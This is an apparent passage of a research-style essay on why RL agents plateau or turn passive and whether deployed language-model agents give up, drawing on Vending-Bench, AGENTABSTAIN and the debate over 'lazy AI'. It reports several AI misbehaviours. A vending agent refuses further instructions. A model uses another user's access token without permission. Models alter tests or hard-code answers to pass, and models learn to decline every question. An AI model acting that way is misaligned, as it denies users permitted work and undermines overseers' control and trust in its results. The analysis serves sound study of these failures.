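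On Kinetix, a stronger pull towards earlier policies also delayed the plateau, with only 8,192 copies instead of a million. A learning rate five times lower avoided the early plateau but made training too slow to continue for long. That result fits poorly with the robot experiments, where tuning the learning rate wasn't enough, so the two kinds of step size may be less separate than those experiments suggest.

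The analysis covers only tasks with dense rewards, where small improvements in behaviour increase the return. A stronger pull towards earlier policies would not help in MountainCar, because it would keep the car parked.

### Plateaus in language models

Larger batches can also get a language model improving again after a plateau, though the known gains are small. In *BroRL* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They continued training one copy with 16 attempts per prompt, as before, and another with 512.

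| Training | Extra hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the plateau | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts per prompt | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts per prompt | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |

Across more than 10,000 results on individual problems, the copy with 512 attempts did better by an average of only 0.33 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant. On some benchmarks, neither copy improved consistently.

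Besides making more attempts per prompt, the second copy had a higher learning rate and a total batch eight times as large, even though it used fewer prompts per step. Khatri and colleagues found that using fewer prompts with more attempts at each made little difference when the total batch stayed the same, at least between 8 and 32 attempts. In their experiments, larger batches raised the performance ceiling. Models trained with small batches stopped improving on outside tests while they still improved on held-out problems of the kind they trained on. The larger batch may therefore explain much of the result in *BroRL*.

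A larger batch doesn't always improve learning from a given amount of experience. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 64 to 4,096 prompts per batch and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Models trained with up to 1,024 prompts per batch learned about equally well from the same number of answers, but with larger batches the results no longer matched. When the researchers doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same score. A larger batch may also leave a plateau in place if the step size grows with it. In the noisy optimisation above, the final distance hardly changes with a tenth of the noise and ten times the step size.

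A KL anchor to the starting model can cause a different kind of plateau. Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the anchor's penalty can grow until it dominates training and the policy barely changes. Towards the end of the project's first run, the model's validation scores fell. The researchers replaced the anchor with a recent version of the model, cleared the optimiser's running averages, and continued with the same set-up, and the scores rose again. Because they made both changes at once, it's unclear which one helped.

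Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a mathematical reason to move the anchor. They constructed a problem in which the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six. Training first makes decent responses more likely at the expense of the best ones, as in the three-action problem where passing displaced acting well. The average reward rises throughout, but the best response becomes so rare that training stalls. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, the number of updates grows roughly like

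$$e^{1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

apart from constants and smaller factors. This is about 22,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 485 million for $\varepsilon = 0.0025$. The delay occurs even with exact gradients, so larger batches can't remove it.

A fixed anchor doesn't prevent this. It has to be weak for the model to approach the best reward, but a weak anchor also lets the best responses become rare. Huang and colleagues prove that repeatedly moving a strong anchor to the latest policy avoids the problem for a simplified class of models. Unlike a fixed anchor, a moving one limits how far the policy moves at a time without limiting how far it can eventually go. But moving the anchor doesn't end every plateau. The recipe that stalled in *BroRL* already moved its anchor periodically.

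### Selecting among runs

If a fraction $f$ of independent runs collapse, the chance that all of $n$ runs collapse is

$$f^n$$

With $f = 0.5$, the chance that all eight runs collapse is 0.4%. With $f = 0.9$, it is 43%, and getting it below 1% takes 44 runs. Selection is therefore a practical remedy for occasional collapse, but it needs many more runs when collapse is frequent.

The formula assumes that runs fail independently, so it can greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail when they share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the reward or the settings make every run fail, and that otherwise each run fails half the time. A single run then fails 60% of the time. Ten independent runs with that failure rate would all fail only 0.6% of the time, but these ten would all fail about 20% of the time. Adding more runs cannot bring that figure below 20%. If the shared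 cause is certain, $f$ and $f^n$ are both 1. All 18 of the bidding agents trained with REINFORCE under the original settings failed to keep earning high reward, so choosing the best of them would have achieved little.

Population-based training selects agents repeatedly during training. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained between 10 and 80 agents at once, each with its own settings. In one version, every 1 to 10 million steps, an agent in the bottom fifth copied the weights and settings of a random agent in the top fifth, multiplied each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and continued training. Because the method changes settings as well as selecting agents, it can end a plateau whose cause all the agents share, if that cause is one of the settings it varies.

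On a set of 3D tasks, the best of 40 agents that copied from one another reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% when 40 agents trained separately with random settings. On four Atari games, the copying agents reached 181%, compared with 147%. Copying weights helped partly because when one agent happened to discover something useful, the others could acquire it too. Results were best when the agents copied both weights and settings.

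Robotics researchers still use population-based training. In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) found that their results varied greatly between runs, and that the method let them train two robot arms to pass objects to each other. *Isaac Lab* (2025) presents a robot simulator that includes a version of the method because some runs progress quickly while others stagnate.

Selection can also make agents worse in the long run. Lowering the learning rate or exploring less often improves the score immediately, so frequent selection favours agents that do this and may discard those that would eventually have done better. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found that population-based training could fall behind a simple random search for this reason. Repeated copying also makes the agents more alike, so they are more likely to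 fail together. The paper's remedy is to divide 32 agents into four groups that select at different intervals, of up to 50 million steps, and to let good agents move between groups. Even when all agents had the same settings, selection improved performance by favouring lucky agents.

Whatever the interval, selection removes passivity only if passive agents score lower. Average reward rose as language models learned to decline every question, so selecting on it would have spread that behavior.

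Populations can help without selection too. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) trained 64 policies with a method that lets them influence one another's updates. On one drone task, the population succeeded 88% of the time, while a single policy never succeeded in six runs. However, the population used 64 times as much simulated experience, and six failures don't show that separate runs would always fail. If each run had a 90% chance of failing, all six would fail 53% of the time, but all 64 would fail only 0.1% of the time.

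### Matching the remedy to the cause

These problems can produce return curves that look the same. A better test is to continue training twice from the same checkpoint, once unchanged and once with a single change, and score both runs under the original reward. Returning to an earlier checkpoint may recover lost performance, but it is likely to be lost again if the training stays the same. The search agent's trainers, for example, also strengthened its entropy bonus.

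| Cause | If the same training continues | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing earns the most reward | Inaction becomes more consistent | Change the reward |
| Acting would pay, but the agent rarely tries it | It may recover, after a wait that can be impractically long | Search for varied behaviour, give demonstrations, or add a log barrier; an entropy bonus works best early |
| The actor or its output has a zero gradient | It stays stuck, even with good data | Sample other actions for the critic to rate, keep the policy random, or use smooth outputs |
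| Penalties for wrong answers teach a model to decline everything | It usually stays silent for thousands of steps, though one model partly recovered | Train it to answer with a stated confidence, or make declining pay only on questions it gets wrong |
| Credit for final answers discourages tool use | Calls fail more often or disappear | Correct the credit on tool calls, or pay a temporary bonus for using tools |
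| Entropy collapse | Attempts stay alike, and noise in the grading can dominate | Return to an earlier checkpoint and protect variety |
| Loss of plasticity | Learning usually gets worse | Limit weight growth, or replace unused units as continual backpropagation does |
| Policy changes are too large for the noise | The policy keeps changing without improving, and may get worse | Pull it towards recent policies, or collect more experience per round |
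| A fixed KL anchor holds the policy back, or fails to stop the best responses becoming rare | Progress stalls, possibly for an exponentially long time | Move the anchor to a recent policy |
| Bad luck in one run | It may stay behind | Select among independent runs |

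## Whether language-model agents in use give up

The failures described so far developed while training was changing an agent's weights. Developers normally stop changing a language model's weights before they release it, so an agent in use can't become passive in the same way. If it stops halfway through a task, the cause must be a tendency it already had, the text that has built up during the task, or the software that connects it to its tools.

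### GPT-4's reported laziness

In November 2023, users complained that GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, was getting lazy. Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting lazy* quoted a user who had asked for a table and received only its first three lines. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reported that others received incomplete code.

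OpenAI (2023), which makes ChatGPT, replied on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the behaviour was unintentional, and that it was looking into a fix. In a second post, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, it added that a problem may affect only some prompts and take a long time to notice. A fault in the November version could therefore explain complaints that came weeks later. But The Decoder reported that users had been complaining of worse performance for months.

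Another theory was that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, a product manager, told GPT-4 Turbo, then the newest version, that it was May in some prompts and December in others. He got longer answers for May, though a longer answer isn't necessarily more complete. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result.

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo intended to leave fewer tasks unfinished (*New embedding models and API updates*). *OpenAI Embeddings* (2024), a news report on the release, pointed out that OpenAI was vague about what else it had improved. Ten days after the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", according to Fortune (2024).

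In this episode, users noticed unfinished work, and the developer treated it as a fault and released a new model in response. The public statements don't establish what caused the behaviour, how common it was, or how much the update helped.

### Selection by developers

The reward used in training may not penalise unfinished work, and may even favour it, as when language models got more reward by declining every question. But user complaints like these can lead the developer to change the reward or the training examples and train the model again to be less passive.

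This kind of selection can detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model stops early on one request in 10,000. A test with 1,000 requests would miss the problem 90% of the time, but if users send 10 million requests a day, about 1,000 will end early.

User complaints only discourage passivity that users can recognise. A user can see that a table stops after three lines, but may never find out that an agent read only 40 of 100 files before reporting that none of them contains an error. Complaints therefore favour both agents that finish their work and agents that convincingly appear to.

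### Software agents that stop too soon

Researchers have looked for less visible forms of early stopping by reading records of what agents did. *The Danger of Overthinking*, which introduced the term "premature disengagement", covers 19 models that tried to fix real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified test. Another language model read about 4,000 records and scored each from 0 to 10. Four experts also scored 20 of the records, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

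Models trained to reason at length averaged 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others. But the score covers disengaging early, planning without acting, and issuing several actions without waiting for results, so we can't tell from the averages how often agents quit.

Even the questions about disengagement don't separate overconfidence from giving up. *ADORA* (2026) reprints one such scoring prompt, which covers both whether the model is overconfident in its solution and whether it thinks it can't solve the problem. An agent that submits an untested fix because it looks right has stopped too early without giving up.

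Early stopping also depends on how developers connect the model to its tools. When OpenAI's o1 called tools through its built-in format instead of writing its actions as text, its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and the share of problems it solved rose from 29% to 48%. The weights were presumably the same. *The Danger of Overthinking* cautions that the built-in format can't explain the whole improvement, because switching to it raised o1's result on a different test of tool use only from 36% to 41%.

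### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents a simpler but much longer job. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. The agent emailed suppliers, ordered stock and set prices, while a second agent, standing in for an on-site worker, filled the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

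Every model, on average, stopped selling before its runs ended. Acting was worthwhile, since the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. A person who played once, for five hours, kept selling throughout and finished with $844.

Most breakdowns began with the same mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived, and got an error. The agents could have solved the problem by trying again later, but many did something else.

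In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent announced that it was closing the business. When it kept being charged the daily fee, it reported the charges to the FBI as theft and refused all further instructions to continue. It still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. An agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared that its business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it reread a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. Its weights had not changed, so it had still been able to do the job when it gave up.

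Other runs only looked like giving up. An agent based on o3-mini repeatedly wrote that it would move on to the next day instead of calling the tool to do so, and it called no tools for about 1,300 messages. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed active throughout, sending its supplier increasingly extreme legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived.

Backlund and Petersson also removed the daily fee for one model, GPT-4o mini. Sales did not rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. They suggest that it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost, but five runs are weak evidence for this because results varied so much between runs.

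### Whether agents stop because their memory is full

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. Agents may stop working early as their context fills up. In *Vending-Bench*, the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and could look up older information only if it had saved notes. The table shows when the context filled up and when sales stopped, averaged over each model's runs.

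| Model | Days until memory full | Days until sales stopped | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | 13% |

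Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the two numbers of days, and conclude that a growing context can't be the whole explanation. But the correlation rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst results are identical, as if they came from a single run. The higher correlation doesn't show that full memory causes the breakdowns either. An agent that writes more per simulated day fills its memory in fewer days and also gets through fewer days before the message limit, which could produce the correlation by itself.

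The experiment with different memory sizes is more informative. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, so more text may have made the job harder. Yet its performance also deteriorated with a memory of only 10,000 tokens. All the models could have read at least 100,000 tokens, so none was close to its real limit. The experiment didn't test agents that approach that limit or know how much room they have left.

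*The Danger of Overthinking* reports no significant link between its scores and a model's context size, but its example compares two models with the same context size.

### Agents of 2026

By 2026, the leading agents kept their vending machines running. *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017 on it in February 2026. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, wrote at the time that the best models no longer struggled to stay coherent over long periods (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*). In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that three newer models had managed competing machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

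*AutoVend*, a similar test published in October 2026, describes a mistake much like the one that ruined many runs in 2025. An agent based on Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites, and the system rejected all 49 of its allocations because the warehouse didn't have enough of the right products. The agent ended the day and waited for its delivery. The other failures involved too much activity. In another run with the same model, the agent ordered 80 more units of a product with no recent sales, although the warehouse already held 2,158. None of the four kinds of failure in *AutoVend* is abandoning the business, but the paper presents them as illustrations and doesn't measure how common they are.

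Persistence has therefore probably risen, at least in this kind of task. The tests differ too much to show how far it has risen, and their scores measure skill as well as persistence. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Claude Opus 4.6 kept going but made about 13% of that.

A lower score needn't mean less persistence either. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. He said this was because Anthropic, the developer, had removed a part of training meant to teach business skills.

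Programming tests show a similar gap between persistence and success. Google's benchmark for Android programming, described in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), measures how many of 30 tasks an agent solves and how close it gets to a full solution, even when it fails. Seven leading models from late 2026 solved 23–40% of the tasks, with average completion of 81–86%. If solved tasks count as fully complete, the failed attempts were about 68–79% complete on average. These agents rarely quit near the start, but the figures don't show whether they stopped too soon or made a mistake near the end.

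In a test called Butter-Bench, language models directed a robot through simple household tasks. People completed 95% of the tasks, and the best model completed 40%. *Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026), a blog post, reports that the main problem was poor spatial understanding, and that models had the robot spin in circles until they became disoriented. The models therefore failed mainly because they couldn't do the tasks, rather than because they stopped early.

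Agents that don't give up may still fail to explore. Andon Labs put an agent based on GPT-5.5 in charge of a real café in Stockholm and asked it to justify the opening hours. Petersson said it analysed past sales and concluded the hours were ideal, because the café had sold nothing outside them. The café had never been open at other times, so the agent, like the one parked in MountainCar, had no data on the alternative.

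### Agents that act when they should decline

A more persistent agent may also carry on when it should stop. The news article *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that, during testing, Claude Opus 4.6 lacked the credentials to submit a code change, so it found another user's access token and used it without permission.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error using 263 program-generated pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should do the first task in each pair. The second differs in one detail, such as a missing tool or two records that disagree, that makes the task wrong, harmful or impossible to justify, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

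An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. If it ignores the difference and acts with probability $p$, it passes with probability

$$p(1-p) \leq 0.25$$

so neither constant action nor constant refusal scores anything. The 17 models passed between 33.0% of pairs (GPT-4o) and 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). On average, they succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and 59.1% of those they should have declined. All 17 models handled 36% of the first kind correctly, but only 9% of the second.

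Agents failed in 19.4% of attempts at tasks they should have done, but these failures include mistakes as well as needless refusals. Agents did almost 10 percentage points worse when these tasks required changes to the environment, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of making several tool calls. Agents therefore probably gave up wrongly in much less than a fifth of attempts.

When the agents should have declined, they behaved as follows:

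| Behaviour | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Declined and told the user | 59.9% |
| Carried on as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Took no critical action, but didn't explain or ask | 17.8% |
| Acted, then told the user they had declined | 2.6% |

The behavior in the third row is the closest to giving up. Stopping was right in these cases, but the user doesn't learn what went wrong. Kimi K2.5 did this in 37.6% of its attempts.

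Across generations, Claude and Gemini models got better at declining, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at doing tasks but worse at declining. Developers receive complaints both when models wrongly decline and when they fail to decline, and may respond to these differently, but the benchmark can't show which training changes produced these trends.

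Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model and designed half the tasks to be unsuitable for action. Their results therefore don't measure how often agents act wrongly in ordinary use, where most requests are presumably reasonable. But they show that making agents more willing to continue would not always be an improvement.

### Why an agent might stop

One possible reason to stop is that the task is hopeless. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether failure could be predicted from the internal activity of three small models as they worked on crafting and shopping tasks. In most cases, simple classifiers could tell likely failures from likely successes in the first round or two. In the best case, stopping the unpromising attempts cut the amount of generated text by 60% while preserving about 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Such a large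 reduction was possible only because the agents had carried on with failing attempts. Their networks contained information about failure, but the agents evidently made little use of it to stop.

An agent would often be wrong to stop when its confidence was low. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked larger models to state their confidence at each step of long research tasks. A successful attempt had higher confidence than a failed one only about 60% of the time at the halfway point, compared with 50% by chance and 85% at the end. The agents often changed direction in between. On one set of hard web-search questions, 87% of attempts included at least one detected change, with an average of 8.5. Low confidence halfway through often reflected an approach that the agent later dropped.

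In *Vending-Bench*, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly judged the task hopeless. It wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money. Lack of ability explains more here. The agents misread the delivery date, didn't recover from the error, and in one case stopped using the correct format for calling tools. Among the software agents, smaller models also had worse overthinking scores, perhaps because they understood less of what their tools returned.

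Imitation of human text may explain what happened after the first mistake. After several messages about a collapsing business, a closure notice is a plausible continuation. The resignation letters and legal threats also resemble human writing. But the o3-mini agent made the same initial mistake and stopped without writing anything like them, so imitation may have affected how agents broke down more than whether they did.

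Training for brevity would explain GPT-4's three-line table better than it would explain an agent writing to the FBI. A penalty on long answers could produce such a table, though OpenAI never said it used one. Companies also let customers choose how much work a model does. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* announced new controls over the model's effort, and o1 solved 21% of the software problems it was given at a low effort setting and 29% at a high one. An operator can therefore make an agent less thorough without changing its weights.

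To separate these explanations, researchers could copy an agent's situation just before it stopped, change one thing, and run each version many times. If the agent keeps working when a false delivery date is corrected, it had stopped because of that mistake. If it keeps working at a higher effort setting, it was able to continue but was limiting its effort. Petersson described how Andon Labs can do this for agents with real jobs, by copying the agent's history from the real business and continuing it in a simulation. The company has replayed a request for a song associated with the Nazis 25 times for each of four models, and the same method would work for the moment when an agent declares its business closed.

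## The argument that training removes dispositions that cost reward

The selection argument is based on an analogy with evolution. Laziness dies out in animals because lazy animals leave fewer offspring. Similarly, a lazy agent earns less reward, so training should keep changing the agent until the laziness disappears. The argument depends on five premises, and each has failed in at least one known case.

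### Five premises

1. The disposition lowers the score that training optimises. Li and Shi's theorem prover lost points for errors and gained nothing for finished proofs, so attempting nothing earned the highest possible score.
2. The loss shows up in situations that training samples. In MountainCar, an agent that never reaches the hilltop has no data on what it loses by staying parked.
3. The update can reach and change whatever produces the disposition. After the simulated ant of Dohare and colleagues forgot how to walk, its network had lost so much of its ability to learn that it failed to relearn in the remaining steps.
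4. The pressure outweighs noise and side effects in the time available. The bidding agents of Kumar and colleagues improved, overshot and then earned almost nothing for the rest of training, and the stalled robots of Beukman and colleagues kept changing without improving.
5. Training removes the disposition itself, and not only its expression during training. The digital organisms described by Lehman and colleagues evolved to stop replicating only when they received the test inputs.

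If a premise fails, the selection argument gives no reason to expect the disposition to disappear, though chance or a later change to the training may still remove it. The argument also needs all five premises to hold at once. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%.

The pressure from training can become very weak, and side effects can even reverse it. In the models that Che and colleagues studied, the update still favoured answering easy questions but had become extremely weak. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* shows that training can discourage tool calls on balance, even in a group where every attempt used the tool and most succeeded.

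### Costly for the reward, the developer or the agent

People who call a disposition "goal-inefficient" may mean that it lowers reward, that it defeats the developer's aim, or that it defeats one of the agent's own aims. Training acts only on the reward, so a developer who dislikes a behaviour has to change the reward or the training examples, or drop the model. An agent with its own aims might correct the disposition without training, for example by leaving itself reminders.

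A behaviour can make a model useless to its developers without lowering its reward, as with the theorem prover that attempted nothing and still received a perfect reward. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a less clear case. The model had to pick the better of two research ideas, and its reward depended only on the choice and the format. After about 23,000 training steps, its answers became very long and its reward dropped sharply. Then the answers shrank to nine tokens, just enough to state the choice, and the reward recovered to its earlier level.

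The paper calls this reward hacking because the model had stopped reasoning. But the shorter answers earned no less reward, so training did not push the model to start reasoning again. The developers lost something only if they wanted the reasons for the prediction as well as the prediction itself.

People often switch between these meanings when arguing about AI. If training removes dispositions that lower reward, it doesn't follow that it removes dispositions the developer dislikes, or that it leaves an agent efficient at pursuing its own aims.

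### Why reward can't separate dispositions that behave alike

The expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of training spent in situation $s$ and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ there. Any situation with $d(s) = 0$ drops out of the sum. Two policies that behave the same way in every situation that training visits therefore earn the same reward, whatever they would do elsewhere.

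Suppose one agent works until its task is finished, and another does the same but quits after 200 steps. If no training task takes more than 150 steps, they earn the same reward, and more training on the same tasks won't favour either. If one task in 10,000 takes longer than 200 steps and quitting loses a full point, the quitter loses an average of 0.0001 points per task. The difference is real, but noise can easily hide it. Adding long tasks would do far more to remove the quitting than training for longer on the old ones.

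The same problem arises when two methods lead to the same answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to science questions by shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and checking whether it fits. The paper conjectures that training encourages this when it rewards only the final answer, because "nothing in the objective distinguishes a derived success from a searched one". It adds that guessing and checking always beats giving up under such a reward. If so, rewarding only the final answer can make a model more persistent while leaving it with poor methods. The paper suggests penalising the process as well as the outcome, but hasn't tested this remedy.

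A model might also avoid showing, during training, the behaviour that training would change.

When two dispositions earn the same reward, which one the model develops depends on its starting point, chance, and which disposition it learns more easily. Much of the disagreement about lazy AI is about which disposition is easier to learn.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on lazy AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with current methods would wipe out humanity. An AI too lazy to take over the world would seem to avoid this, so the book's online supplement discusses why developers can't simply build one.

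In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that passivity conflicts with usefulness, which gives companies a commercial reason to train it away. When some AIs acted a bit lazy, companies retrained them to push harder. More difficult work, such as developing medical cures, requires more initiative, so companies will train for more initiative. As tasks get harder, a tendency to do useful work also becomes harder to separate from a tendency to persevere. *Can we just make it lazy?* adds that a company that built lazy AI would lose out to its competitors.

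The other part of the argument is structural, and it would apply even if every company wanted lazy AI. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a large international project that penalises an AI for working harder than a problem needs. They predict this would produce only a "surface patch" that wouldn't last as the AI became able to cure cancer, reflect on itself and modify itself. They think a planner that steers the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that steers it only a little and never builds anything that steers harder.

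That last condition is the difficult one. Suppose a task takes an agent 10 units of effort, but the agent could use 2 units to build a helper that would use 1,000. If the agent minimises only its own effort, it builds the helper. If it minimises all the effort it causes, it does the task itself, since 10 is less than 1,002, but then the designer needs a way to count all the effort that results from the agent's actions.

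An agent that stops when a result is good enough has a similar weakness. If it accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of success, it has no preference between a modest plan that works 92% of the time and a drastic one that works 99.9% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such an agent isn't stable, because it has no objection to building a successor that optimizes harder, or to making itself optimize harder if that is easy.

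The forum post *Laziness in AI* proposes writing laziness into the objective. Half of an AI's utility would depend on not working too hard in the next hour, half of the remainder on the hour after that, and so on. Less than 0.1% of the utility would depend on anything after the first ten hours, so long schemes wouldn't be worth the effort, but the same would be true of long useful projects.

A reply to the post points to quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best. The reply adds that such an agent can't do anything very complex or clever, and that a small risk per action adds up. If a harmful plan has ten steps and each action has a 0.1% chance of completing the next one, the agent finishes the plan after about 10,000 actions on average.

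### Evidence for the commercial claim

User complaints do lead companies to act, though not always by retraining the model. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo after users called the model lazy. When users complained for a month that Claude's responses had got worse, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products, including a different default for reasoning effort and an instruction to be less wordy (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026). It had resolved all three by 20 April. The API that other companies use to access Claude was unaffected.

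In that case, the company had changed how much its agent thought and wrote, and then responded when users complained about quality. Companies evidently want good results at an acceptable price rather than as much effort as possible. They now routinely penalise models for working harder than a problem needs, by lowering the reward for long answers. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that companies wouldn't do this, because persistence is profitable.

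Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a detailed example. Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, writes software and carries out other long tasks. During reinforcement learning, each attempt had an effort setting that fixed its budget. An attempt that used up its budget ended with no reward for correctness, and among equally correct solutions, shorter ones earned more. By the end of this training, Beam solved more software problems than before it, using about the same number of tokens. It also made better use of large budgets. At an effort setting of 512, it solved 41% of the problems, up from 35% about four fifths of the way through training.

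So the commercial claim holds when a model visibly fails to finish valuable work, but it doesn't imply that companies will remove every limit on effort. They have reason to train models that can work hard when a customer pays for it and stop early when the customer doesn't.

### Evidence for the structural claim

In Beam's training, the setting that limits effort still worked after more than 100 million attempts, even as the model became more capable. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a limit to hold while the reward enforces it, as it did throughout this training. Their claim is about systems that can redesign themselves or build successors, and no experiment on current models tests it directly.

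Simplicity alone doesn't favour steering. A policy that outputs "do nothing" in every situation is about as simple as possible, which is one reason small agents learn it so easily. A thermostat is also simple, and it stops heating when the room is warm enough. But the structural claim compares only systems capable of tasks like curing a disease, which neither of these can do. In such systems, a limit on effort has to cover delegation, self-modification and every other way of getting more done with little effort, which plausibly makes the limit complicated. How strongly training favours the simpler structure is an open question.

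The answer may depend on where an AI's abilities come from. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 forum post, argues that an AI can achieve difficult feats only by searching for actions that bring about some outcome or by imitating skilled people. According to the post, search makes an AI ruthless by default, while imitation does not, because most of the people it copies aren't ruthless. It also claims that today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and that superhuman AI will have to rely on search.

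If this is right, we can infer little about how lazy a superhuman model would be from how lazy current models are. A commenter objects that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training, and that models which start from imitation might keep human-like goals as they learn to search. The post's author replies that over a long period of independent discovery, the system would need some way to select which new ideas to keep, and that this selection would gradually dilute what the model had learned by imitation. This prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, and the post doesn't support it with an experiment.

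In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith questions whether safety requires a general limit on effort. He agrees that an AI which optimises very hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses certain kinds of action, such as seizing power. Such an AI could work hard within those bounds, and could have somewhat flawed motives without causing a catastrophe. He concedes that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that none of its refusals covers.

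Carlsmith also objects to treating bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard while ignoring good behaviour. By the same standard, if a collapsed training run counts as evidence that training fails to remove passivity, the many runs in which agents became more persistent should count as evidence to the contrary.

### The opposite prediction

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to make AI lazier, and also deceitful and sycophantic. Computation costs money, they argue, so a company choosing between two models that look equally good at coding will probably drop the one that costs twice as much to train and takes twice as long to answer. Graders usually see only the result, so a model that takes a shortcut and makes the result look good gets the same credit as one that does the work properly. Blocking one shortcut leaves others, so over time the cheapest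 behaviour that satisfies the graders prevails.

The part about shortcuts has good support. Reflection AI had another model inspect successful solutions for cheating, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers, and gave cheating attempts the same reward as failed attempts of equal length. The developers had to keep updating the inspection rules as Beam found new ways to cheat. This also shows that developers can counter shortcuts during training.

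The part about cost is weaker, because the company pays for the computation and that expense usually isn't part of the model's reward. It affects the reward only if someone designs the training that way, for example with a length penalty or a token limit.

Without any such penalty, answers often get longer during training, whereas they should get shorter if training favoured low effort by itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, used GRPO to train three models on maths problems, rewarding only right answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had first learned from worked solutions. GRPO then raised the average length of Llama's answers from 633 to 697 tokens and left Mistral's almost unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B went straight to GRPO, and its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 518 for a version trained only on worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning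 with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* cites a mathematical analysis in which reinforcement learning increases length by default, but reports an opposing effect in its own agents.

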